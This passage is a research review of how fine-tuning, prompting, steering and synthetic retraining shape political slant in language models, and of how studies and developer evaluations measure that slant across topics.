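### Fine-tuning or prompting

A user can also prompt a model to take a particular side without fine-tuning it. Paschalides and colleagues compared an untuned model with a prompt that named the position, a fine-tuned model without that prompt, and a fine-tuned model with it.

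Fine-tuning greatly widened the gaps between political positions on questionnaires. The progressive-left and centre versions of the untuned models were 2.44 points apart on the political compass, compared with 7.38 after fine-tuning. On another questionnaire, with a scale from -100 to 100, the gap between the two most distant positions grew from 4.2 to 28.5. Also naming the position in the prompt added little. Neighbouring positions were harder to separate, and the fine-tuned progressive-left and left-wing models differed by only about one point on the compass's economic scale, which could easily be chance.

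The advantage of fine-tuning over prompting was much less clear when the models had to say whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills in Congress. The researchers placed each model on the same 0-to-1 scale as real members and counted a score within one standard deviation of the group's average as a good match. The prompted untuned models matched their group in 7 of 15 cases, as did the fine-tuned models without a prompt. The fine-tuned models with a prompt matched in 9. The paper's table also marks scores as acceptable by what seems to be a looser rule, which fine-tuning meets in 13 cases and prompting in 8.

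Even a good match on the bills would be hard to interpret, because each question gave the party of the bill's sponsor. A model could do well by backing one party's bills without considering their content.

The untuned models were also weak baselines, since base models follow instructions poorly. Graham and colleagues made a fairer comparison with GPT-4.1, which is already a chat model. They put five of the partisan training examples in its prompt and asked new questions about economics. This produced most of the shift that fine-tuning had caused. Fine-tuning had a clearly larger effect than the prompt only on other subjects. For a chatbot that answers questions in one field, a good prompt may therefore produce nearly as much slant as fine-tuning, and the prompt is much easier to remove.

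### News that a model writes for itself

A model can become more one-sided even when its original training set is balanced. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, with 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then used the model to generate a synthetic version of every article, trained the next model on those versions, and repeated the process for ten generations.

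A classifier rated 46.8 percent of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9 percent as centrist, which leaves about 5 percent on the left. Fine-tuning on the balanced real articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 percent, and it then climbed to 67.6 percent by the sixth synthetic generation before levelling off. The centrist share stayed at around a third, so left-leaning articles had almost disappeared.

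The way the models generated text probably contributed. Wang and colleagues had them do so deterministically, which normally means always choosing the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives "illegal immigrants" a probability of 55 percent and "undocumented immigrants" 45 percent. Ordinary sampling would produce both phrases, but deterministic generation produces the first every time, so the second never appears in the next model's training text.

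The classifier may be another weakness. It was accurate on articles by journalists, with an F1 score of 0.92, but it may have misclassified text from later generations, which was less coherent. However, the researchers also followed one article about Trump's immigration policy through the generations and found that the wording increasingly presented the policy as strong and effective. The shift was therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

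Newer work suggests that this kind of escalation is unusual. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a trait such as flattery or cynicism about people, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. With free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 trials. It usually stayed the same or faded, and when it grew, the text tended to become incoherent.

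Roe and colleagues found that traits strengthened reliably only when preference tuning continued from the previous model's weights and rewarded the model's own recent answers. They included no political trait, so a political slant could behave differently. Still, a company that kept updating a chatbot to prefer its own answers would have more reason to worry about a growing slant than one that fine-tuned a fresh copy on old output.

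### Telling opinions from tone

An answer can combine one side's position with the other side's language. Agiza and colleagues give two answers from Llama 3 to the statement that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, a view more common on the economic right. The answer after preference tuning was strong agreement, on the grounds that this would promote "a more equitable economy for everyone". The answer after training on social media posts was also agreement, but the stated reason was that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy, which is an argument for the opposite view. Both answers would count as right-leaning on a questionnaire, though a classifier that relies on vocabulary might well label the first as left-leaning.

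Forced-choice questions are the best way to separate a model's opinions from its wording, because the score depends only on which option the model picks. Graham and colleagues checked their results with A/B questions that a program scored by letter, and found the same pattern. Classifiers like the one Wang and colleagues used can't separate opinion from wording. *Qbias* describes its own models as slanted mainly in their language.

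To test how much tone matters, Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in their training text in a chatbot's friendly style while keeping the content. Models trained on these answers still shifted in the same direction, but less. The arguments alone were enough to produce some slant, and the academic tone seems to have added to it.

A model's hostility should be tested separately from its political opinions. Hu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without hostile or self-congratulatory tweets, and it would have been useful to give that model a political questionnaire. If it still took the Republican position on most statements, that would show that a model can learn a party's opinions without its hostility.

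A middling questionnaire score can result from opposed answers that cancel out, as can an ideological bias score near 0. Rozado thinks such cancelling is probably why base models scored near the centre, whereas DepolarizingGPT seems to give moderate answers throughout.

To find out whether a model has only learned to imitate, researchers need to ask each question three times: once for a liberal view, once for a conservative view and once without naming a side. He and colleagues always named a side, so their results don't show whether the model had a slant of its own. It might have given an ordinary answer to someone who asked about mask mandates without naming a side. Paschalides and colleagues left the side out in one condition, but their training prompts told every model that it had a "strong and unwavering political ideology". Rozado put neutral instructions around each question, so those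 results are better evidence of a slant that users would see without asking for it.

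## How slant learned on one topic spreads to others

A language model trained on one side's answers about race may also change its answers about science, even if none of the training data is about science. Chen and colleagues found this with IdeoINST, their set of GPT-4's partisan answers to questions on six topics. A company that fine-tunes a model for one field will probably test it only in that field, so it could miss changes elsewhere.

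### Training on one topic at a time

Chen and colleagues made 12 versions each of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, fine-tuning each version on about 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about one of six topics. They then tested every version on all six topics and had GPT-4 label the answers. Their ideological bias score runs from -1 to 1, and negative numbers indicate a lean to the left.

Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 both started out well to the left on race, gender and the economy. Llama-2-7B was almost balanced on the other three topics, while GPT-3.5 also leaned left on science and, less strongly, on immigration. The table shows the results of training them on right-leaning answers about race.

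| Topic tested | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (the trained topic) | -0.83 | 0.51 | -0.82 | 0.69 |
| Crime and guns | -0.06 | 0.39 | -0.11 | 0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | -0.66 | 0.68 | -0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | -0.78 | 0.12 | -0.85 | 0.45 |
| Immigration | -0.02 | 0.09 | -0.29 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.00 | 0.16 | -0.52 | 0.35 |

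After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on the topic of race, the share of its answers on science that leaned left fell from 57 to 6 percent, and the share that leaned right rose from 5 to about 40 percent. Llama-2-7B shifted much less on science, but it shifted as far on the economy as on race.

Most of the other training topics had similar effects. After right-leaning training, Llama-2-7B's score rose by an average of about 1.0 on the trained topic and 0.5 on the others. For GPT-3.5 the averages were about 1.3 and 1.2, so it hardly mattered which topic the training covered. Left-leaning training had little room to move the topics that already leaned left, but it had a large effect on the others. Llama-2-7B's immigration score fell from -0.02 to between -0.74 and -0.82 after left-leaning training on any of the other five topics.

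After right-leaning training, each of Llama-2-7B's scores on the trained topic was within 0.02 of the training answers' own score, based on GPT-4's labels. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the model had already seen the questions and may simply have reproduced the training answers.

GPT-3.5 also slanted its answers on topics outside its fine-tuning data, sometimes more strongly than the data itself. Recall of the training answers can't explain this. GPT-4 had labelled only 35 percent of the answers in the right-leaning science data as right-leaning, yet after training on them, GPT-3.5 gave right-leaning answers to 91 percent of the questions about crime and guns. It had evidently learned something from the science answers besides how strongly to lean.

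Slant did not always spread in Llama-2-7B. Right-leaning training on immigration moved the model's score on crime and guns to the left, from -0.06 to -0.25, and right-leaning training on crime and guns left its immigration score unchanged. Politicians often discuss crime and immigration together, so how closely two topics are related doesn't alone explain the spread.

Chen and colleagues also compared four models and concluded that larger ones are easier to shift, because GPT-3.5 moved furthest. But only the two Llama 2 models share the same pretraining data, and the larger of them moved less, at least to the left. They attribute this to the larger model's stronger left lean before fine-tuning.

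### Smaller and more diluted training sets

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality to see how few would shift its scores on other topics. After 100 left-leaning answers, its scores were close to -1 on the economy and race and about -0.7 on immigration. Training on 500 answers shifted them little further. After 100 right-leaning answers, its scores on the economy and race moved well to the right, but its immigration score hardly moved until the model had trained on more answers.

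In another test, the researchers mixed 1,000 partisan answers about gender into Alpaca's 52,000 ordinary instruction-response pairs, making about 2 percent of the data partisan. The model still shifted substantially on the other topics. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone had moved the model to the left, so the right-leaning answers also had to offset that shift.

However, 2 percent still meant 1,000 partisan answers. Chen and colleagues didn't try 100 answers with the full Alpaca set of 52,000 ordinary pairs, so it is unknown whether so few would affect the model's answers on other topics.

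### Keeping the topics apart

Chen and colleagues removed training questions on one topic that also touched any of the other five, because a question about race and genetics, for example, would also teach a model about science. But they kept such questions in the tests. The test for a version trained only on crime could include an immigration question about crimes by immigrants, and a partisan answer would count as spread between topics even though the question is partly about crime. These questions probably can't explain large shifts between topics as distant as science and guns, but they may inflate the figures for topics that overlap more.

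The wording of the test prompt may matter more. Chen and colleagues' template for generating answers calls for "a distinct political ideology" and alignment with a right, left or neutral perspective. If they used it in the tests, as seems likely, the scores measure which side a model takes when asked to take one. A user who just asked whether a vaccine was safe might see a much smaller change.

### Opinion or partisan style

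The trained models may only have picked up a partisan style that GPT-4 recognises on any topic. For example, many right-leaning answers in IdeoINST stress individual responsibility and merit. A model that used such language in every answer could look right-leaning on science without changing its position on anything.

Chen and colleagues answer this objection with results from the political compass test, using the test's own scoring, which is based on agreement or disagreement with each statement. Left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic the models were trained on.

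Left-leaning training shifted the ideological bias scores, which were based on Claude 3 Sonnet's labels, left by 0.35 to 0.71. Right-leaning training shifted GPT-3.5's scores right by 0.63 to 0.89, but Llama-2-7B's by only 0.03 to 0.34.

Claude's labels are weak evidence against the objection, because Claude and GPT-4 probably classify the same phrases as partisan. The compass's scoring is better evidence, since adding a conservative phrase to an answer doesn't turn disagreement into agreement.

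The compass result isn't conclusive either. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning and changes to the prompt each had a significant effect on compass scores. A general effect of fine-tuning can't explain why left-leaning and right-leaning training moved the models in opposite directions, but it could explain a shift as small as 0.03. The compass also includes questions on the trained topics, so the overall score doesn't separate the spread to other topics from changes on the trained ones.

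Graham and colleagues provide stronger evidence that positions change. Their economics training also shifted GPT-4.1's choices on A/B questions about other subjects, and style can't explain that shift because the model only picks an option. On OpinionsQA, a set of survey questions, the model's partisan score also moved in the expected directions, but only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The change in positions therefore seems real, but scores for free-text answers may exaggerate it.

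### Spread from less political text

IdeoINST consists of answers to openly political questions, but Graham and colleagues found that text that is far less political can have similar effects. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on their economics answers moved it by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left on other subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. These subjects included criminal justice and the environment. The model also shifted on everyday matters such as holidays and food, but it hardly moved on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

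Training on 62 answers to practical questions about business and finance had about three-quarters as large an effect. Training on 50 workplace advice answers written in the style of a diversity-minded consultant moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did.

Even fine-tuning on 100 answers about music that mentioned no party, politician or policy caused a political shift. One version of the answers expressed a preference for country music, and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. The country version moved GPT-4.1 to the right on other subjects, and the other version moved it to the left.

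A similar experiment with sport had a different result. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned models to like teams from either the American South or the coasts. The researchers expected each model to drift toward its region's politics. Many of the models' political answers changed, but the two models behaved similarly, and neither moved clearly toward one party. Both also became less coherent, which could have hidden a weak effect. Another possible explanation is that a person's favourite team predicts their politics less well than their favourite kind of music does.

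The size of the spread also depends on the model. In Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, training on the economics answers shifted answers on other subjects by only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left, and Graham and colleagues don't know why.

### Why steering against Biden stayed narrow

When Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B to be hostile to Joe Biden, it became hardly more negative about other politicians, even Kamala Harris.

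The ordinary Alpaca pairs may have helped keep the change narrow, but they can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues mixed their answers about gender into the same Alpaca set at a similar rate, and the slant still spread.

A more promising explanation is that political opinions are correlated. In the text that models learn from, someone who opposes affirmative action usually holds other conservative views too, so a general move to the right is an easy way for a model to fit right-leaning answers about race. Hostility to Biden is weaker evidence of a person's other views, because people also attack him from the left, and a model can fit those training answers by changing only how it responds to his name. The Alpaca pairs would have discouraged general hostility to people, but probably contained too little politics to prevent a general move to the right.

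The bundling explanation also fits the music result, because musical taste is another clue to a person's politics. Graham and colleagues similarly suggest that the model picks up an identity from the training text and applies it elsewhere. Some of the spread may be much cruder, however. When asked about physical directions, their models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in 54 or 55 percent of answers, up from 47 percent before training. The left-leaning models did so in about 41 percent.

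Another possibility is that the two experiments measured different things. Yan and colleagues counted negative answers about named people, while Chen and colleagues scored opinions on issues. The model steered against Biden may have moved to the right on taxes without anyone noticing, and the models trained on right-leaning answers may give no more negative answers about Harris than before.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of a model, one on conservative attacks on Biden, one on left-wing attacks on him, and one on conservative answers about taxes that name no politician. They would then ask all three the same questions about other issues and politicians, without telling them to take a side.

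If bundled opinions cause the spread, the conservative attacks should move the model to the right on issues and the left-wing attacks should not. If both sets of attacks affect only answers about Biden, then training on a person has narrower effects than training on an issue.

### A partisan direction inside Llama

The bundling explanation would be more convincing if models' internal representation of partisanship were shared across many topics. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each.

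Researchers can look for information in these numbers with a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the text a score. The weights define a direction, and the score shows how far the text's activations lie along that direction.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to separate Republican from Democratic tweets, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The best result was an AUC of 0.945. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time.

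Some of the probe's score may come from recognising individual politicians rather than their party, since each politician wrote many of the tweets. Tam tested the probe on tweets it had not trained on, but doesn't mention putting all of a politician's tweets in either the training set or the test set.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Tam used activation steering, adding a multiple of a direction to the activations as the model generates text. This changes the output without further training or changes to the prompt.

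Tam tested the steering on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. When steered to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for fairer coverage. When steered to the right, it called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed an invented quotation to a Republican congressman. The model's answers about which car to buy changed little with the direction of steering, but its answer to a question about the American Dream did change.

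Steering sometimes failed or had the opposite effect. When steered to the right, the model completed a sentence about repealing Obamacare with a list of medical organisations opposed to repeal. Tam published examples instead of a score for all 150 sentences, so it is unclear how often steering worked.

### What training for neutrality leaves in place

In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared the chat model with its base model. Across 84 sentence openings, scores along the partisan direction spanned 1.75 for the base model but only 0.40 for the chat model. The base model often continued a sentence as an advocate would, while the chat model listed several points of view.

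Tam then broke the activations down into smaller features, such as one that responds to attacks on the Biden administration. Five of these features had recognisable political content, and they were occasionally active in the base model but never in the chat model. Steering with a single feature could make the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat model still gave a balanced description. Tam concludes that the training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's answers without removing it.

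That may be too strong, because steering along the whole direction did change the chat model's text in *The Amplifying Mirror*. At the same nominal strength, steering with one political feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as steering along the whole direction, so weaker steering may explain the chat model's resistance. Different prompt formats could also explain part of the contrast, since the model's outputs resembled web pages, with bylines and podcast blurbs, in the earlier paper and a chatbot's answers in the later one.

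If the partisan structure does survive, fine-tuning on partisan text may only have to reconnect it to the model's answers. That would help explain why a hundred examples can be enough, but Tam didn't fine-tune a model to test the idea.

### One direction, several languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama chat model using the difference between its average activations on liberal and conservative texts, all in English. Adding or subtracting that difference moved the model's political compass answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French as well as in English.

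This suggests that the model's representation of political leaning is at least partly independent of vocabulary, which is further evidence that the slant is not just a matter of style. But steering left many answers unusable. In Turkish, at the strength the researchers used for their main English result, steering in the liberal direction raised the number of unusable answers from about 1 to 33 out of 62. The Turkish shift in that condition is therefore based on fewer than half of the questions.

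### Whether a shared direction explains the spread

A shared partisan direction in a model's activations would account for much of the spread. Training on race that pushed activations along this direction would also shift the model's answers on science, but not its advice on cars. A single direction explains less well why Llama-2-7B moved left on guns after right-leaning training on immigration. Tam also found signs that partisanship has more than one dimension. The line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one separated the parties with an AUC of only 0.715, far below the trained probe's.

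*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on fine-tuned models. The researchers used IdeoINST to fine-tune a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of four models for each topic, then looked for neurons (single units inside the layers) that behaved differently in the two versions. About 4.35 percent of neurons differed on all six topics, and the researchers call these general political neurons. Another 0.65 percent were specific to particular topics.

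Zhang and colleagues then copied the general neurons' activations from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it generated text. The original's answers moved to the right on all the topics. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly changed answers on that topic.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models again with the output weights of the general neurons frozen. They measured the spread as the root-mean-square shift in score across the five untrained topics. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spread fell from 0.63 to 0.42. They report a reduction of about 20 percent, but these figures give a reduction of about a third. Freezing the same number of random neurons didn't reduce the spread.

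Freezing the shared neurons left about two-thirds of the spread, so they account for only part of it, though other neurons may have learned the same thing in their place. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model learned a partisan style, because the prompts asked for a political leaning and the judge model could only label answers left or right.

Zhang and colleagues also did not measure a partisan direction like Tam's, which combines many neurons. To test whether such a direction causes the spread, researchers could train Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning answers about race and check whether its activations on science questions move along the direction. They could then cancel that movement while the model answers. If its science answers returned to their baseline, movement along the direction would be what spreads the slant from race to science.

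## Measuring slant across political topics

Because slant can spread between topics, researchers need tests that cover many of them. They have given models questionnaires, writing tasks, parliamentary motions and election surveys. Results depend heavily on the format, so the same model can look strongly left-wing on one test and moderate on another.

### Questionnaires

The political compass test offers four answers to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies of language models had told the model to pick one of the four. When they left that instruction out, GPT-4 gave no usable answers, and the most compliant of their ten models answered only about three-quarters of the statements. They read 100 of the unusable answers and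 found that the model had argued both sides in 63 and refused in only 6. Forcing a choice therefore removes the balanced answers that a user would often get.

Small changes in wording also affected the forced answers. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic scale and -1.9 on the social scale when asked how it perceived each statement, but -3.2 and -4.4 when told to state its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Still, both models in this part of the study stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so the direction of the lean was more reliable than its size.

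Röttger and colleagues also had the two models write blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each statement. In these pieces, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral 7B with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests that the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to agree, whatever the statement's politics.

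These models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. *Navigating the digital spectrum* gave the compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other settings. Instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores.

The researchers also worked out the test's unpublished scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer, so a few unstable answers can noticeably change a model's economic position. In their design, random answers average out near the centre, so a small model with a score near 0 may be guessing.

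Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero (2024), in *The Elusiveness of Detecting Political Bias in Language Models*, tested models on the original compass questions and on positive and negative paraphrases. They concluded that direct questions do not consistently reveal a model's leanings, because the answers shift easily with subtle changes in phrasing and context. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, write that a model whose answers change with the wording may have no stable bias and may not understand the question well. Consistent answers across paraphrases are better evidence of a real leaning.

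The best defence of questionnaires is that different ones tend to agree on whether a model leans left or right. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites Rozado's results from several questionnaires as a reason for using the Political Compass test. This agreement supports using the test to measure which way a model leans, but not how far. It is also weaker evidence if the questionnaires share flaws, such as forced choices.

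### Writing tasks on many issues

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real users' writing requests, because people often ask chatbots to write something but seldom ask them to rate their agreement with a statement. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about" an issue, and kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every version with every template gives about 2.5 million prompts.

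The researchers ran a subset with 1,000 templates on eight models and collected five answers to each prompt. A judge model labelled every answer on a scale from 1 (only positive about the issue) to 5 (only negative), with a separate label for refusals. They considered a model to have a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral version had the same label.

GPT-4o mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, neutral on 69 and positive or negative on 111. Some of the one-sided results are what most people would want, such as negative texts about domestic violence. Others concern contested policies, such as the almost entirely positive texts about gender-inclusive language. The model's texts about the ethics of abortion, however, were neutral.

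The phrasing of the issues may explain part of that contrast. The issues on which GPT-4o mini was most neutral, such as "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", were phrased as subjects of debate. "The use of gender-inclusive language" describes a practice, and a request for a blog post about a practice can easily sound like a request to promote it. The model might have given both sides if the prompt had said "the debate over gender-inclusive language".

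On 20 issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered polls on the website iSideWith. They scored both the voters and the models' texts from -1 to 1 by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores differed from those of Democratic voters by about 0.3 and from those of Republican voters by about 0.8.

They also found the models more extreme than either party's voters on half of these issues, but this is partly a result of the method. A group of voters scores near 0 when its members disagree, while a single voter with a firm opinion scores 1 or -1, as does a model that takes the same mild position in every text.

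### Votes on parliamentary motions

Whoever writes a questionnaire chooses which issues it covers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* reduces the influence of that choice by using thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The researchers kept only the part of each motion that calls for action, since the introductions often contain persuasive language. They told each model to vote for or against the motion, with abstention as a third option in Spain, and compared its votes with the parties' votes.

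The researchers then placed the models on two scales that political scientists have used to rate European parties, one running from economic left to right and the other from culturally liberal to traditional. To do this, they fitted a regression that predicts the parties' ratings from their votes and applied it to the models' votes.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with the far right. The map shows this slant less clearly. In the Netherlands, the models' economic scores were about 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, near the middle. Their cultural scores were about 5 to 6, though several of the parties they agreed with most scored 1 or 2. The regression was fitted to parties that vote along ideological lines, so it may place models near the middle if they vote less predictably.

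A tendency to vote yes could also distort the comparison. A model that votes for almost every motion will agree most with the parties that support the most motions, whatever their politics. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall pattern remained.

In another experiment, the researchers attributed each motion to different parties and measured how the share the model supported changed. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 52 when the prompt attributes them to the Spanish party Vox, its score for Vox is -8 percent. GPT-4o mini had strongly negative scores for right-wing parties in all three countries. The method separates a model's reaction to a policy from its reaction to the party behind it, which questionnaires usually cannot do.

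### Comparing models with voters and politicians

Political scientists often infer legislators' positions from who votes with whom, without deciding in advance which votes are left-wing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, applied these methods to 43 models. They had the models act as members of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, as justices deciding 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and as voters answering 46 policy questions from a large election survey.

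For Congress, they used W-NOMINATE, which places members who often vote together close to each other. For the survey, they used principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of answers that varies most between respondents. This combination accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the answers, so most of the differences between voters' opinions do not fit on a single left-right line.

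The models' votes on congressional bills spread them across nearly the whole gap between the parties. On the survey, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were further left than the average strong Democrat. The results probably differ because a bill's description often does not make clear which side it favours, which made the models' votes less consistent. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, was among the most liberal on both congressional bills and Court cases, but its answers also depended on the order of the options, so its position may be mostly noise.

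Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a moderate average can hide strong positions on opposite sides. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Liberal and conservative positions did not balance out across the survey, however. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were further left than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were further right than the average strong Republican's.

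Their measure of inconsistency also adds no information beyond the mean score. They scored each conservative answer 1 and each liberal answer -1, then calculated the variance. With only these two values, the variance is always 1 - m², where m is the mean. The models' average variance was 0.60, which for a single model would correspond to about 82 percent of answers on one side and 18 percent on the other. Scores for each issue are much more informative than the variance, which doesn't show whether the opposing answers are on different issues or how strong the answers are.

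A test on real conversations gives a clearer example of a misleading average. Several newer models answered political questions that users had once asked ChatGPT, and three judge models labelled the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had a net liberal lean (the liberal share of answers minus the conservative share) of 7.1 points, close to the 6.3 points of the original ChatGPT answers. But Grok took sides much more often. Its answers were 20.4 percent liberal and 13.4 percent conservative, compared with 12.8 and 6.5 percent for ChatGPT.

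### The developers' own tests

OpenAI wants a model to remain objective whatever the slant of the user's question. Its October 2025 test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A judge model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
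- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The overall score runs from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the company says its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier models. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote also scored above 0.

The score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. A model that flatters both sides could get the same score as one that flatters only the left. OpenAI reports that charged liberal prompts caused more bias than charged conservative ones, but that could be because the liberal prompts were more provocative. One of them refers to "racist border militarization" and dying children, and it is hard to write a conservative prompt of exactly equal force.

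OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers to real users show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, up to 10 percent of those could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic defines even-handedness as giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in formats including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers to each pair were equally helpful. It separately recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

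| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic tested the models under different conditions. Claude had its usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which included instructions to be politically balanced. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference in setup.

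Like OpenAI's score, the percentage does not show which side received the worse answers. Anthropic now runs such evaluations before each model launch. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 96 percent. With scores this high, the test can barely distinguish between the leading models, but it could still detect a fine-tuned model that had become much worse.

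### Combining topics into one score

Suppose researchers score two invented models on four topics, from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | -0.7 | -0.3 |
| Climate | -0.5 | -0.2 |
| Policing | 0.8 | -0.1 |
| Immigration | 0.4 | -0.2 |
| Mean | 0.0 | -0.2 |
| Mean distance from neutral | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Model A's mean score is exactly neutral, while Model B's is slightly left of neutral. The mean distance from neutral, which ignores whether the slant is left or right, is three times as large for Model A as for Model B. Model A is left-wing on health care and climate and right-wing on policing and immigration. A police department choosing an assistant would learn much more from the third row than from the mean.

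The mean distance has its own weakness, because random variation always increases it. A model that chose left or right by coin toss on 20 questions per topic would have a mean distance of about 0.18, almost the same as Model B's.

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a model's political lean stays the same when the prompt changes and whether it is consistent across policy areas. A model could give the same answers under every wording and still have no consistent ideology.

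A model's overall score depends on how topics are weighted as well as on its answers. If 40 of 100 questions are about health care, 40 about climate, 10 about policing and 10 about immigration, Model A's mean over all questions is -0.36. Anthropic gives every pair of prompts equal weight and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. A model's score could then change from year to year as public priorities change, even if its answers stayed the same.

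The choice of topics has a similar effect. In the test on real conversations, 66 prompts were about alternative histories involving the Nazis, and judges labelled about 39 of Grok's answers to them (59.4 percent) conservative. These made up roughly a third of all Grok's conservative answers. Leaving out this unusual topic would make Grok look considerably more liberal.

### Refusals, language and repeated answers

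The way researchers count refusals can change a score a good deal. Suppose a model gives 40 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones to 100 questions and refuses the other 50. Its score is -0.30 if researchers count the refusals as neutral and -0.60 if they leave them out. Neither figure shows whether the model refused conservative requests more often than liberal ones, so researchers should report refusals separately for each side.

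The language of the prompt affects a model's stance most in international disputes. Alali and colleagues tested nine models on 24 issues and found that, when the disputing countries spoke different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Changing the language shifted stances more than adding arguments or reversing the question did. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government's position, while the other models mostly opposed it.

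Translating an English test is only a partial solution, because machine translation can change a question's stance, and its quality can vary with the party whose words it translates (Lerner and Yvon, 2026, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*).

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Some researchers avoid this by recording only the model's most likely answer, but this hides how close the choice was. If fine-tuning cut the probability of a vote in favour of a motion from 95 to 55 percent, the recorded vote would stay the same. Asking the question repeatedly with ordinary sampling would reveal the change, and so would examining the probabilities directly. The parliamentary study used these probabilities to measure how certain each model was.

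### Where the neutral point lies

Calling a model biased implies some idea of what an unbiased answer would be. Aldahoul and colleagues note that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" for this reason. They prefer to describe where a model stands relative to real people. But developers need a target to train toward, and there are at least four candidates.

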